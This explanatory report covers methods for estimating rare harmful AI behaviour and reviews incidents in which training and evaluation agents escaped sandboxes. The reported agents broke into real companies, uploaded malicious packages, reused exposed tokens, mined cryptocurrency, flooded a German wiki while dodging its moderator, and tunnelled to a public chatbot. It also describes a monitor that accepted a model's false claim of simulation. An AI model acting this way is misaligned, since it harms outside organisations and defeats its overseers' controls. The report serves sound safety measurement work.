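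A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku measured something closer to actual behaviour. The team sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term from the dangerous instructions. The average error for the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, 100 answers are too few to measure probabilities much below 1%, so this result provides little evidence about extremely rare answers.

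The largest extrapolation in these tests was by a factor of 900. In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues describe calculating risks for millions of queries from tests of a few thousand. The straight line may continue that far, but their measurements do not show that it does.

### Making a rare behaviour common

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier forecasts measure the probability of one fixed sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, they instead estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They first asked five models the same 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times per question. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one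 harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

The sum of the weights, divided by the number of answers sampled, estimates how often the original model would answer harmfully. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is a thousandth as probable under the original model as under the unsafe version. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would probably produce no harmful ones. In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to match its results.

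The estimated risk also depended strongly on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia was about one in 8 million, but for the riskiest paraphrase it was 28%. They then used 30% of all the paraphrases to accurately forecast the highest risk in the other 70%. The forecast was tested on unseen wordings of the same questions, and it covered only 2.3 times as many paraphrases as it was based on.

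Importance sampling works only if the altered model or altered inputs actually produce the behaviour. An early study of the problem, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), tried to do without examples of the behaviour by working from a model's internals. It used tiny models of one to four layers and estimated how often random input would make a particular token the most probable next one. The study used about 4.3 billion inputs per case to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then had to estimate them with the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

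Their main method based on the model's internals recorded its activations just before the output, split each record into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, but it assumed that the two parts were independent. The method's estimates were better than those from plain sampling but worse than those from importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, points out that uncorrelated activations may still be dependent, and that the resulting error mostly makes rare events look too common.

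Wu and Hilton still saw promise in using a model's internals because some behaviours are almost impossible to find by search. Their example was a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to calculate if codes are treated as random. They acknowledged that the behaviours people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions in the outside world, which their single-token experiments did not include.

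A rare event can also be split into a chain of more common ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score the severity of each answer, keep the prompts that produced the most severe ones, and search for similar prompts whose answers are at least as severe. If they keep the top tenth twice and 30% of the final group reaches the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method needs no access to a model's internals, and the models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate the probability of extremely long answers. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution of token sequences, and Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

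The method also needs a severity score that rises gradually. Answer length is one such score, but many side effects either happen or do not. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that either tries to hack a website or doesn't, and therefore allows methods only a yes-or-no label for each answer. The benchmark tests how efficiently a method can generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour. Such examples would show developers what to look for and make importance sampling more accurate.

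The researchers sampled 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and labelled all one billion answers. This gave them genuine examples for 21 tasks, in which the model showed a behaviour such as swearing or mentioning goblins with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in ten. The benchmark compares each method's examples with the genuine ones using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

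The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer samples the original model until it produces enough real examples and then trains it further on them. No training method from earlier research was clearly more efficient than this. Writing special prompts or altering activations took less compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning needed about a million runs to match them.

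In one of the swearing tasks, the model swore in about one of 18,000 answers, so each real example took 18,000 attempts on average. After 3.7 million runs, the fine-tuned model had a KL divergence of 3.1 from the real examples, so it produced a typical real example about 22 times too rarely. The best prompting method used only 19,000 runs, but its divergence was 25.1, which made a typical real example about 80 billion times too rare. Altering activations, the technique that Angell and colleagues relied on, produced mostly gibberish containing swear words. Blending such a sampler with the original model, as they do, generally reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it.

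Prompting and altered activations also did poorly on four tasks with models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. All methods did worse on a pair of more complicated behaviours in answers of up to 2,048 tokens, partly because KL divergence accumulates over the length of an answer. Agents' episodes can be much longer, so generating realistic examples of rare side effects is likely to be even harder.

### Agents that act over many steps

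Angell and colleagues suggest extending importance sampling to longer interactions by multiplying the weights from all the turns, but they tested only single answers. The product can be extreme. If the unsafe version made each of an agent's moves twice as likely over 100 turns, the weight of that episode would be 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). To be useful, the unsafe version would have to stay very close to the original model for most of the episode.

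*SafetyDrift* (2026) models an agent's steps as a Markov chain. Each state describes the data the agent has accessed, the capabilities it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The probabilities of moving between states determine how likely the agent is to eventually reach a safety violation.

Doubling the length of an episode can more than double the risk of a harmful action, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance at each step of obtaining a password it does not need and, once it has the password, a one-in-100 chance at each step of using it on an outside system. The chance that it uses the password this way is 3.5% in an episode of 100 steps and 10.5% in one of 200. The risk triples because the agent has more time both to obtain the password and to use it. If the steps were independent and each carried the same small risk, doubling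 the length would only roughly double the chance.

All the agents in *SafetyDrift* eventually reached a violation if left unsupervised. In a chain like the one above, any agent would do so given unlimited steps, however small the probabilities. Training episodes have a limited number of steps, so a developer needs to know the probability of a violation within that limit. The violations in *SafetyDrift* were common enough to observe directly, so its results do not show whether the same transition probabilities would predict one-in-a-million events.

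### Applying the methods to a training run

None of these experiments estimated the rate of side effects in agentic training. To use the extreme-value method there, a developer would replace each query with a task in its environment, and the elicitation probability with the rate of side effects per episode on that task. The number of tasks may not be the main difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on 85,267 agent tasks, so a forecast from 900 of them to the full set would stay within the range Jones and colleagues tested.

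Measuring the rates would be harder. Each step an agent takes depends on what its tools return, so a developer cannot calculate the probability of a whole course of action in one pass and would have to run every task repeatedly. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times would take 100,000 episodes. At five minutes per episode, a cluster with 10,000 simultaneous containers could finish them in about 50 minutes, but this would detect only rates of around 1% or more per task. Detecting rates of one in 10,000 would take 10 million episodes, twice as many as a training run of five million episodes.

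The forecast would also apply only to the model and the distribution of tasks that the developer tested. Every update changes the model, so a rate measured on one saved copy may be wrong for a later one. Developers also add environments during training, and the connections of existing ones can change. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and did not study the effects of shifts in it.

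A change in circumstances can make a model much more likely to act unsafely. *AURA-Eval* (2026) stops records of agents' work at a critical decision, changes the circumstances and has a model choose the next action. When the change removed human or automatic oversight before an action took effect, 52.3% of the choices that had been safe in the original scenario became unsafe. The scenarios were deliberately risky, so this figure does not estimate a rate in training, but it shows that a rate measured in one setting can be a poor guide to the rate in another.

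A flaw in a shared service is even harder to forecast. Before the flaw exists, the rate of side effects that depend on it is zero in every environment, so a test gives no small probabilities to extrapolate from. The extreme-value method can predict unusually risky tasks within a known population, but not a change to the whole population.

More representative tests help only partly. OpenAI's deployment simulation method estimates how often models misbehave in conversations resembling real use, but Eshra and colleagues note that it also loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

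The experiments are better suited to comparisons. A developer could test two saved copies of a model on the same tasks to see whether the rate of an unwanted action had risen, or compare tasks to find which most need better isolation. Even inaccurate estimates can be useful for comparing two copies if the same error affects both. Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but outside testers of closed models usually lack.

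Training also generates some of the necessary data, since group-based methods attempt each task repeatedly. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as an early warning. A developer could do the same during training and update the forecast as the model and its environments changed. The forecast's accuracy would depend on finding the unwanted actions in the logs. If the environments were connected to real systems, some of those actions would already have had effects outside the environments.

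## What reviews of stored logs have counted

Developers can search their stored records of past episodes for side effects. The number they find gives a rate only if they also report how many episodes they searched. Two organisations published both numbers in the summer of 2026: Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Both searched evaluation runs, and their rates differ by a factor of about 1,900. OpenAI's review also covers training, but published accounts give its size in petabytes rather than as a number of episodes.

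### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The search began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

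Irregular, a security company that builds evaluations for AI developers, had supplied all the exercises involved. In these exercises, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine on a made-up company's network and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look.

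In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, an internal research model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others on the internet and broke into one company's application.

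Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for this rate would be roughly one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. The interval comes from the Poisson distribution for counts of rare independent events, under which an observed count of six is compatible with an expected count of 2.2 to 13.1.

However, four of the six runs involved the same exercise, the same model and the same coincidence of names. Counting incidents instead of runs halves the rate and makes the interval much wider.

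| What is counted | Number found | Rate per run searched | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a break-in | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Separate incidents | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |

Even the three incidents were not fully independent, because they all happened in one partner's environments, with an internet connection that neither company knew about. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem to the evaluation supply chain rather than treating the cases as independent model failures.

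Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a similar rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The figure adds little independent support because it covers some of the same events. Irregular also traces later disclosures by several of its customers to the exercise with the real domain name, so reports from different developers are not always separate confirmations of a rate.

The rate within that exercise would be more informative. Irregular says only that the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs and left it in a handful. If Anthropic had run the exercise 400 times, for example, four break-ins would be a rate of 1%, and the other 140,600 runs would mostly show how rarely an exercise had this fault.

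The count of six was also too low. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that its July search had missed a set of runs with internet access. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed this fourth incident in an assessment published in September, which brought the total to seven runs.

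Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed the set. The counts of incidents and runs were therefore both too low. Dividing seven by 141,006 would not correct the rate, because the seventh run was not among the 141,006.

### Ten runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute examined 122 runs and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. That is about 8% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. The actions were concentrated in fewer runs than chance would predict, since 19 actions spread at random across 122 runs would have appeared in about 18 of them.

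These runs were also cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models tested, says the agents were allowed to attack specified simulated networks and retrieve a flag, but not to interact with systems outside those networks. Several differences from Anthropic's runs could help explain the much higher rate.

The most obvious difference is in internet access. The institute's agents had open access, which was deliberate in the case of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which Claude *could* have obtained access, including runs in which it never found a connection. Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations are meant to have no connection.

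The instructions also differed. The institute's agents had no explicit rules for using the internet, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause. In Anthropic's evaluations, Claude was falsely told that it had no internet access, which may have discouraged some models from looking for a connection.

The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic looked for unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, whereas the institute counted any unsanctioned action. In one of the institute's cases, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to check whether a system inside the simulation was fetching updates from outside by reusing a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. A search for break-ins at other organisations might have left out an action like that.

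Rates of harmful action also vary by model. For its September assessment, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that was misconfigured so that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute's tests included Mythos 5, while Anthropic's search covered a broader mix of evaluations and models.

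Disabled safeguards explain the gap less easily, because Mythos 5 ran without its cybersecurity safeguards in both sets of tests. The other Claude models in Anthropic's incidents also ran without theirs. Because these safeguards were off, there is reason to expect lower rates in ordinary use than in either set. Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it reported in July.

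Neither organisation varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much of the gap each one explains. But Anthropic's simulated exercise suggests that the rate can be high in particular situations even when the overall rate is low. If models broke out in 80% of real situations like that one, one break-in per 23,500 runs would mean that the situation arose about once in 19,000 runs. A developer could then reduce the overall rate much more by finding faulty exercises than by lowering the 80% to 30%. The simulation may not predict real behaviour this closely, since a model in a simulation is correct if it calls its environment simulated.

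### From evaluation runs to training episodes

At Anthropic's rate, five million training episodes would include about 213 with a break-in, with a 95% interval of 78 to 463 if the runs were independent. Using the three incidents instead gives 106. At the institute's rate, about 410,000 episodes would include an unsanctioned action. The estimate depends largely on which evaluation the rate comes from.

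In a commentary on Anthropic's report, BTW Media warns against using 141,006 as the denominator of a general failure rate. That is the number of runs Anthropic searched, and they differed in model, benchmark, configuration, date and opportunity. Anthropic did not choose them to represent its evaluations as a whole, let alone its training.

The difference in tasks alone makes 213 a poor forecast. Every run in the search was a cybersecurity evaluation, and the model was instructed to attack a system in the exercises that led to the incidents. Most agent tasks in the published training reports involve searching the web or writing code. A model that repairs software has less reason to break into a system, although it may cause other side effects.

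The expected count also depends on how many training episodes could reach the internet and how long they lasted. If only 1% could reach the internet, and those episodes had the same rate as the runs Anthropic searched, the expected count would fall from 213 to about 2. A model may also have much more time to find a way out in an evaluation than in training. Anthropic's affected runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in its run. If every run in the search had lasted ten hours, and the risk had risen in proportion to time, the expected count would also fall from 213 to about 2 if training episodes lasted five minutes.

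Other differences could make 213 too low. Anthropic counted only break-ins, so including stray requests and smaller intrusions would raise the total. Training may also reinforce side effects, which an evaluation cannot do.

Anthropic has also searched some of its training records. After finding the fourth incident, it extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including its reinforcement learning environments, many non-cyber evaluations, the work of its security testing team and logs of subagents (agents that carry out part of another agent's task). A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic found no incidents of this severity beyond the four it already knew about.

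At the rate from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, one break-in per 23,500 transcripts, a search of this size would have covered about 20,000 break-ins. The search may have missed some, but it is very unlikely to have missed enough to explain the difference. The result is therefore good evidence against applying that rate to everything Anthropic's models do.

This result is harder to turn into a rate for training because Anthropic's summary gives a single total for all the transcripts, and subagent logs may divide one episode among several transcripts. Suppose 100 million of the transcripts were complete training episodes and the search would have caught every break-in. By the rule of three, finding none would give an upper limit of 3 in 100 million, or 0.15 break-ins in a run of five million episodes. If the search would have caught only half of the break-ins, the limit would double.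 Both limits assume independent episodes and would apply only to Anthropic's models and environments.

### OpenAI's search of 50 petabytes

OpenAI's records include side effects from training as well as evaluation. The company began a broad review after the Hugging Face break-in and gave an update on 30 September. Steffen Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of activity by its agents. The company was working backwards month by month through about 50 petabytes of logs, using roughly 7,000 graphics processors at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. Three rounds of AI review narrow down the results of a broad search, and human investigators then examine each remaining case.

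OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed its security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. It sorts the cases into five groups:

- bypassing access controls
- using exposed credentials
- injecting queries or commands, which means sending input that a system mistakenly executes
- gaining access to the internal workings of running software
- "agent spam", in which agents post on other people's websites

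OpenAI says that it notifies an organisation when in doubt, and that a notice does not mean an agent saw private information or compromised a system, so the number of notifications is not a count of break-ins. But the total also leaves out activity that fell below the threshold and cases that OpenAI had yet to find. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported on 1 October that the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe case OpenAI had identified. This is consistent with minor side effects being much more common than serious ones.

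Not all of the unintended actions on outside systems came from cybersecurity exercises. In June, for example, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites, and one of their tasks was to research spending on medicines for skin conditions. Such actions can therefore arise from ordinary research tasks, which neither Anthropic's July search nor the institute's test included.

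A later total comes from a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of disclosing only 28 of at least 80 incidents. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified.

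No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also points out that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, and that nobody has separately confirmed them as cyberattacks. If the figures of 80 and 28 are right, a count based on OpenAI's public disclosures would have included only about a third of the incidents the company knew about.

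The figures of 80 incidents and 100 organisations are consistent because one incident can affect several organisations and one organisation can appear in several incidents. Neither is a count of episodes. The attack on Hugging Face counts as one incident, even though about 700 agents took part. The numerator of a per-episode rate would have to be the number of agents' episodes that produced a side effect, so the same attack could add one or several hundred to it.

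The denominator, the number of episodes searched, is also missing. It can't be calculated from the fifty petabytes of data without knowing the average size of a record. The table shows how many episodes there would be at three hypothetical average sizes, assuming the data contained only episode records and OpenAI searched all of them.

| Average record of one episode | Episodes in 50 petabytes | Episodes per notified organisation |
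|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | 50 billion | 500 million |
| 100 megabytes | 500 million | 5 million |
| 1 gigabyte | 50 million | 500,000 |

A run of five million episodes would lead to an average of 0.01 notifications with the smallest records and 10 with the largest. The real search was also unfinished when OpenAI gave the figure of 100, so calculating a proper rate would require the number of episodes searched by then.

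The 100 notifications cover both training and evaluation, so separate totals for each would also be needed. Knowing how many episodes had internet access would make it possible to separate how often agents had access from how they behaved when they had it. But developers may not be able to get that number from their settings, as OpenAI found when agents reached the internet through its package store. A search limited to environments with an authorised connection would have missed those cases, just as Anthropic's July search missed runs that the company did not know were connected.

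Outside assessors may be able to supply some of these numbers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreements allow assessors to receive training and evaluation data as needed for each assessment.

### What a search of logs can establish

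By searching logs, reviewers can prove that a side effect happened, and often how. They can also find cases that nobody outside the company has noticed. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations that its models had broken into, and the two it reached had not detected the activity, so a count based on victims' complaints would have missed both.

The number found is normally a minimum, because a search may have imperfect recall, meaning that it finds only some of the side effects in the logs. If the recall is known, the correction is simple:

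estimated number of side effects = number found ÷ recall

If a search finds 6 cases and its recall is 50%, the estimated total is 12. In a two-stage search, if the first stage passes on 90% of real cases and the second recognises 80% of those, the overall recall is 72%.

A developer can measure a search's recall by checking whether it finds known cases. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents. However, a search that finds only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of high recall. The four incidents were also similar, and a search that finds break-ins during capture-the-flag exercises may be worse at finding side effects of other tasks. For example, the first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it might miss an agent that tampered with an internal service shared by many environments.

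An AI reviewer can also accept the agent's own account of its actions. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated. They caught the other incidents. Cases missed for this reason will tend to be those in which the agent argued most convincingly that its actions were harmless.

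False alarms are another problem, especially in cybersecurity exercises, where agents are supposed to attack things. Irregular found that most existing classifiers flag the agents' legitimate actions as well. The real incidents usually occurred late in a run, after hundreds of turns. Even a reviewer that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless runs would have produced about 1,400 false alarms in Anthropic's July search, compared with six real cases. Making the reviewer less sensitive would reduce false alarms but could also make it miss more real cases.

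Incidents found by outsiders offer another way to estimate how many a developer's search missed. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them. Suppose a developer's search finds 80 incidents and outsiders find 10, including 8 that the developer also found. This suggests that the search catches about 80% of incidents and that there are about 100 in total. The true total is probably higher if both groups tend to find the most conspicuous cases.

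Logs are less reliable as evidence of why an agent acted as it did. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had written that it believed the targets were simulated. By September, after further experiments on the same transcripts, Anthropic had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The new explanation affects what a developer should fix. Closing the internet connection would prevent these break-ins, but a reckless model might still cause side effects in another environment.

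A stored log also shows only one of the ways an episode could have gone. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, so it looked safer than Opus 4.7, which had continued. When Anthropic reran the internal model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time.

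## Case reports of side effects during training

Case reports describe the task, the systems the agents reached and the damage, whereas a count of incidents gives little idea of what the agents were trying to do. Some reports come from training runs. For others, the developer has not said whether it was training or evaluating the agents.

### Cryptocurrency mining on Alibaba's servers

*Let It Flow* reports that the Alibaba team that trained ROME discovered its side effects when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations early one morning, all from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

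The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself.

In one episode, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone control the machine remotely. Agents also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. The mining took computing power away from training, raised costs and, in the team's view, created legal and reputational risk. The team reported no damage to another organisation.

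This case is confirmed to have happened during training. It is also the clearest example of side effects without an obvious purpose, since the tasks neither requested nor required a tunnel or mining. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but the matching times show only which episodes produced it. The team reports no comparison of how often these actions occurred before and after training, which would be needed to show that training made them more likely.

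### OpenAI's agents in May 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in also covers events from two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The agent could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the internal package store. The attempt failed and the agent reached nothing outside OpenAI, but it left a file in the store.

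On 12 May, an agent in another training run could not get a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The note itself did no damage, but OpenAI lists it as the first entry on the message board that agents later used to share ways of reaching the internet.

The next day, a second agent in the same training experiment needed the same file. The experiment gave agents controlled web access through WebCache. After several searches failed, the agent guessed that the file came from Hugging Face and searched for it there using an access token that a user of the site had left publicly exposed. OpenAI reports no damage, but the agent used another person's credentials on another company's service.

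On 26 May, agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. One agent then set up a small application there to relay web traffic. These are the earliest writes to an outside platform that the technical report describes, though OpenAI's agents had already written to other public sites by then. OpenAI describes the source only as "an unrelated research workload", which could mean training or evaluation. It has found no evidence that this activity contributed to the July break-in.

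OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour on 16 September, some of which also involved outside services. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites in October and January to obtain citations or image-search results. In another case, agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites to share it with each other, although their instructions limited them to local files.

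*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one upload in more detail. The model had already solved the question with its own program, but its instructions asked for a web citation, so it put a file online and cited it. Neither article specifies whether these uploads happened during training, though both place some of the other disclosed behaviour there.

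### Wikis and a package registry

The largest number of recorded actions comes from DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits there in about two months, according to the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number of posts at about 17,000. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

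The agents were working on time-limited web research tasks and used the wiki to share answers with one another. The software developer Simon Willison gives a timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). Agents started posting on DseWiki on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. From 16 June they made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

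According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the environment was supposed to let these agents read the web but not write to it. Willison thinks that OpenAI's network controls treated one type of web request as harmless because it normally only retrieves a page. DseWiki's software, first written more than 20 years ago, also accepted edits through such requests. He and Nolan describe harm mainly to the wiki, which the agents filled with their messages and a moderator had to clean up.

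OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, but early reports did not establish whether they were being trained or evaluated. Nolan describes the tasks as evaluations. Willison calls the work a benchmark but refers to the models as being trained. He suggests that reinforcement learning might have taught them which wiki to use, and asks OpenAI to confirm this. He also notes that the agents searched for wikis with this software, which could explain how they found the site even if they were being evaluated.

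Another group of agents caused more disruption at RubyGems, a public registry of packages for the Ruby programming language. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that the first uploads were on 5 May and that more than 2,000 malicious packages followed on 11 and 12 May. The packages made the servers of RubyDoc, a related documentation service, download public documents, such as information about council meetings, from UK government websites.

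OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that its agents had been assigned to fill in spreadsheets and write reports, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*. The agents used RubyGems, a software registry, as a makeshift web browser. The registry had to close new registrations for four days to stop the uploads.

The agents also tried to steal users' access keys through a previously unreported security flaw. The RubyGems team found no evidence that the attempt succeeded, but the Nightingale Collective could not rule it out. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* quotes OpenAI confirming that its agents were responsible. OpenAI called the agents' tasks benign and said it would continue its review of activity "during training and evaluation", which leaves open whether this case occurred during training.

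The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then looked for similar activity on its own sites. According to its findings, quoted in Willison's *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (2026), OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, tried and failed to exploit a public note-taking tool, and sent heavy traffic, including hundreds of thousands of queries to a database service. In the text Willison quotes, the foundation does not identify the agents' tasks or say whether they were in training. Willison guesses that most of the activity came from agents training for research tasks, possibly the same ones that edited the German wiki.

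These three cases may share a cause. The main RubyGems uploads began on 11 May, the same day agents made test edits to a wiki related to DseWiki, and the Wikimedia edits appear to have started on 12 May. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the RubyGems agents accessed 49 of the same files as the agents on the German wiki and used the same methods to retrieve them. If all the agents came from one set of research tasks under the same network rules, the three cases would be one cluster and would be weaker evidence of how often such flaws arise.

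### Government websites

In June, OpenAI's agents broke into Australian government websites, including one belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, partly while researching spending on medicines. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if models accessed the internet in unapproved ways, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison. His remark suggests, but does not confirm, that the breach happened during training.

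Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, two people with knowledge of the incidents told the New York Times. Anthropic had described the activity in a blog post without naming the websites. All the applications were incomplete, and the department did not process them. Willison's extract from the Times report does not include the agents' task or the status of the runs.

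The two cases differ greatly in severity. An incomplete form causes little trouble for a government office, while a breach of a health service could expose private information.

### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI announced stronger isolation and monitoring on 18 August. On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task again reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, the agent could still use a service that looks up website addresses, and it sent queries through that service to a public chatbot. Kahn reports no damage from these queries.

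Kahn says OpenAI was "training and evaluating" the model, which leaves unclear whether the incident happened during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent was in a training run, which OpenAI stopped. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

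Kahn concludes that the August measures were insufficient. One escape shows that they left a gap, but determining whether they made escapes less frequent would require the number of episodes and escapes before and after the change. This agent used a different service from the one that agents had exploited in May, which shows that closing known routes does not eliminate exposure.

### What the cases have in common

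The table compares the eleven main cases. A blocked task is one the agent could not complete as intended because something was missing or unavailable.

| Case | Status | Was the task blocked? | Intended access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Training | Tunnel and mining not needed for the task | Restricted by sandbox |
| Spreadsheet, 8 May | Training | Yes, files out of reach | Internal package store, no internet |
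| Note for other agents, 12 May | Training | Yes, file missing | Package store and controlled web access |
| Exposed token, 13 May | Training | Yes, same file missing | Package store and controlled web access |
| Hugging Face repository, 26 May | Not stated | Not stated | Controlled web access |
| German wiki | Not established | No sign of it, but time was limited | Reading the web |
| RubyGems | Not established | Possibly, for lack of web access | Less than full internet access |
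| Wikimedia | Not established | Not stated | Not stated |
| Australian Medicare | Not established | Not stated | Not stated |
| Visa forms | Not established | Not stated | Not stated |
| Public chatbot, 20 September | Training | Not stated | No internet |

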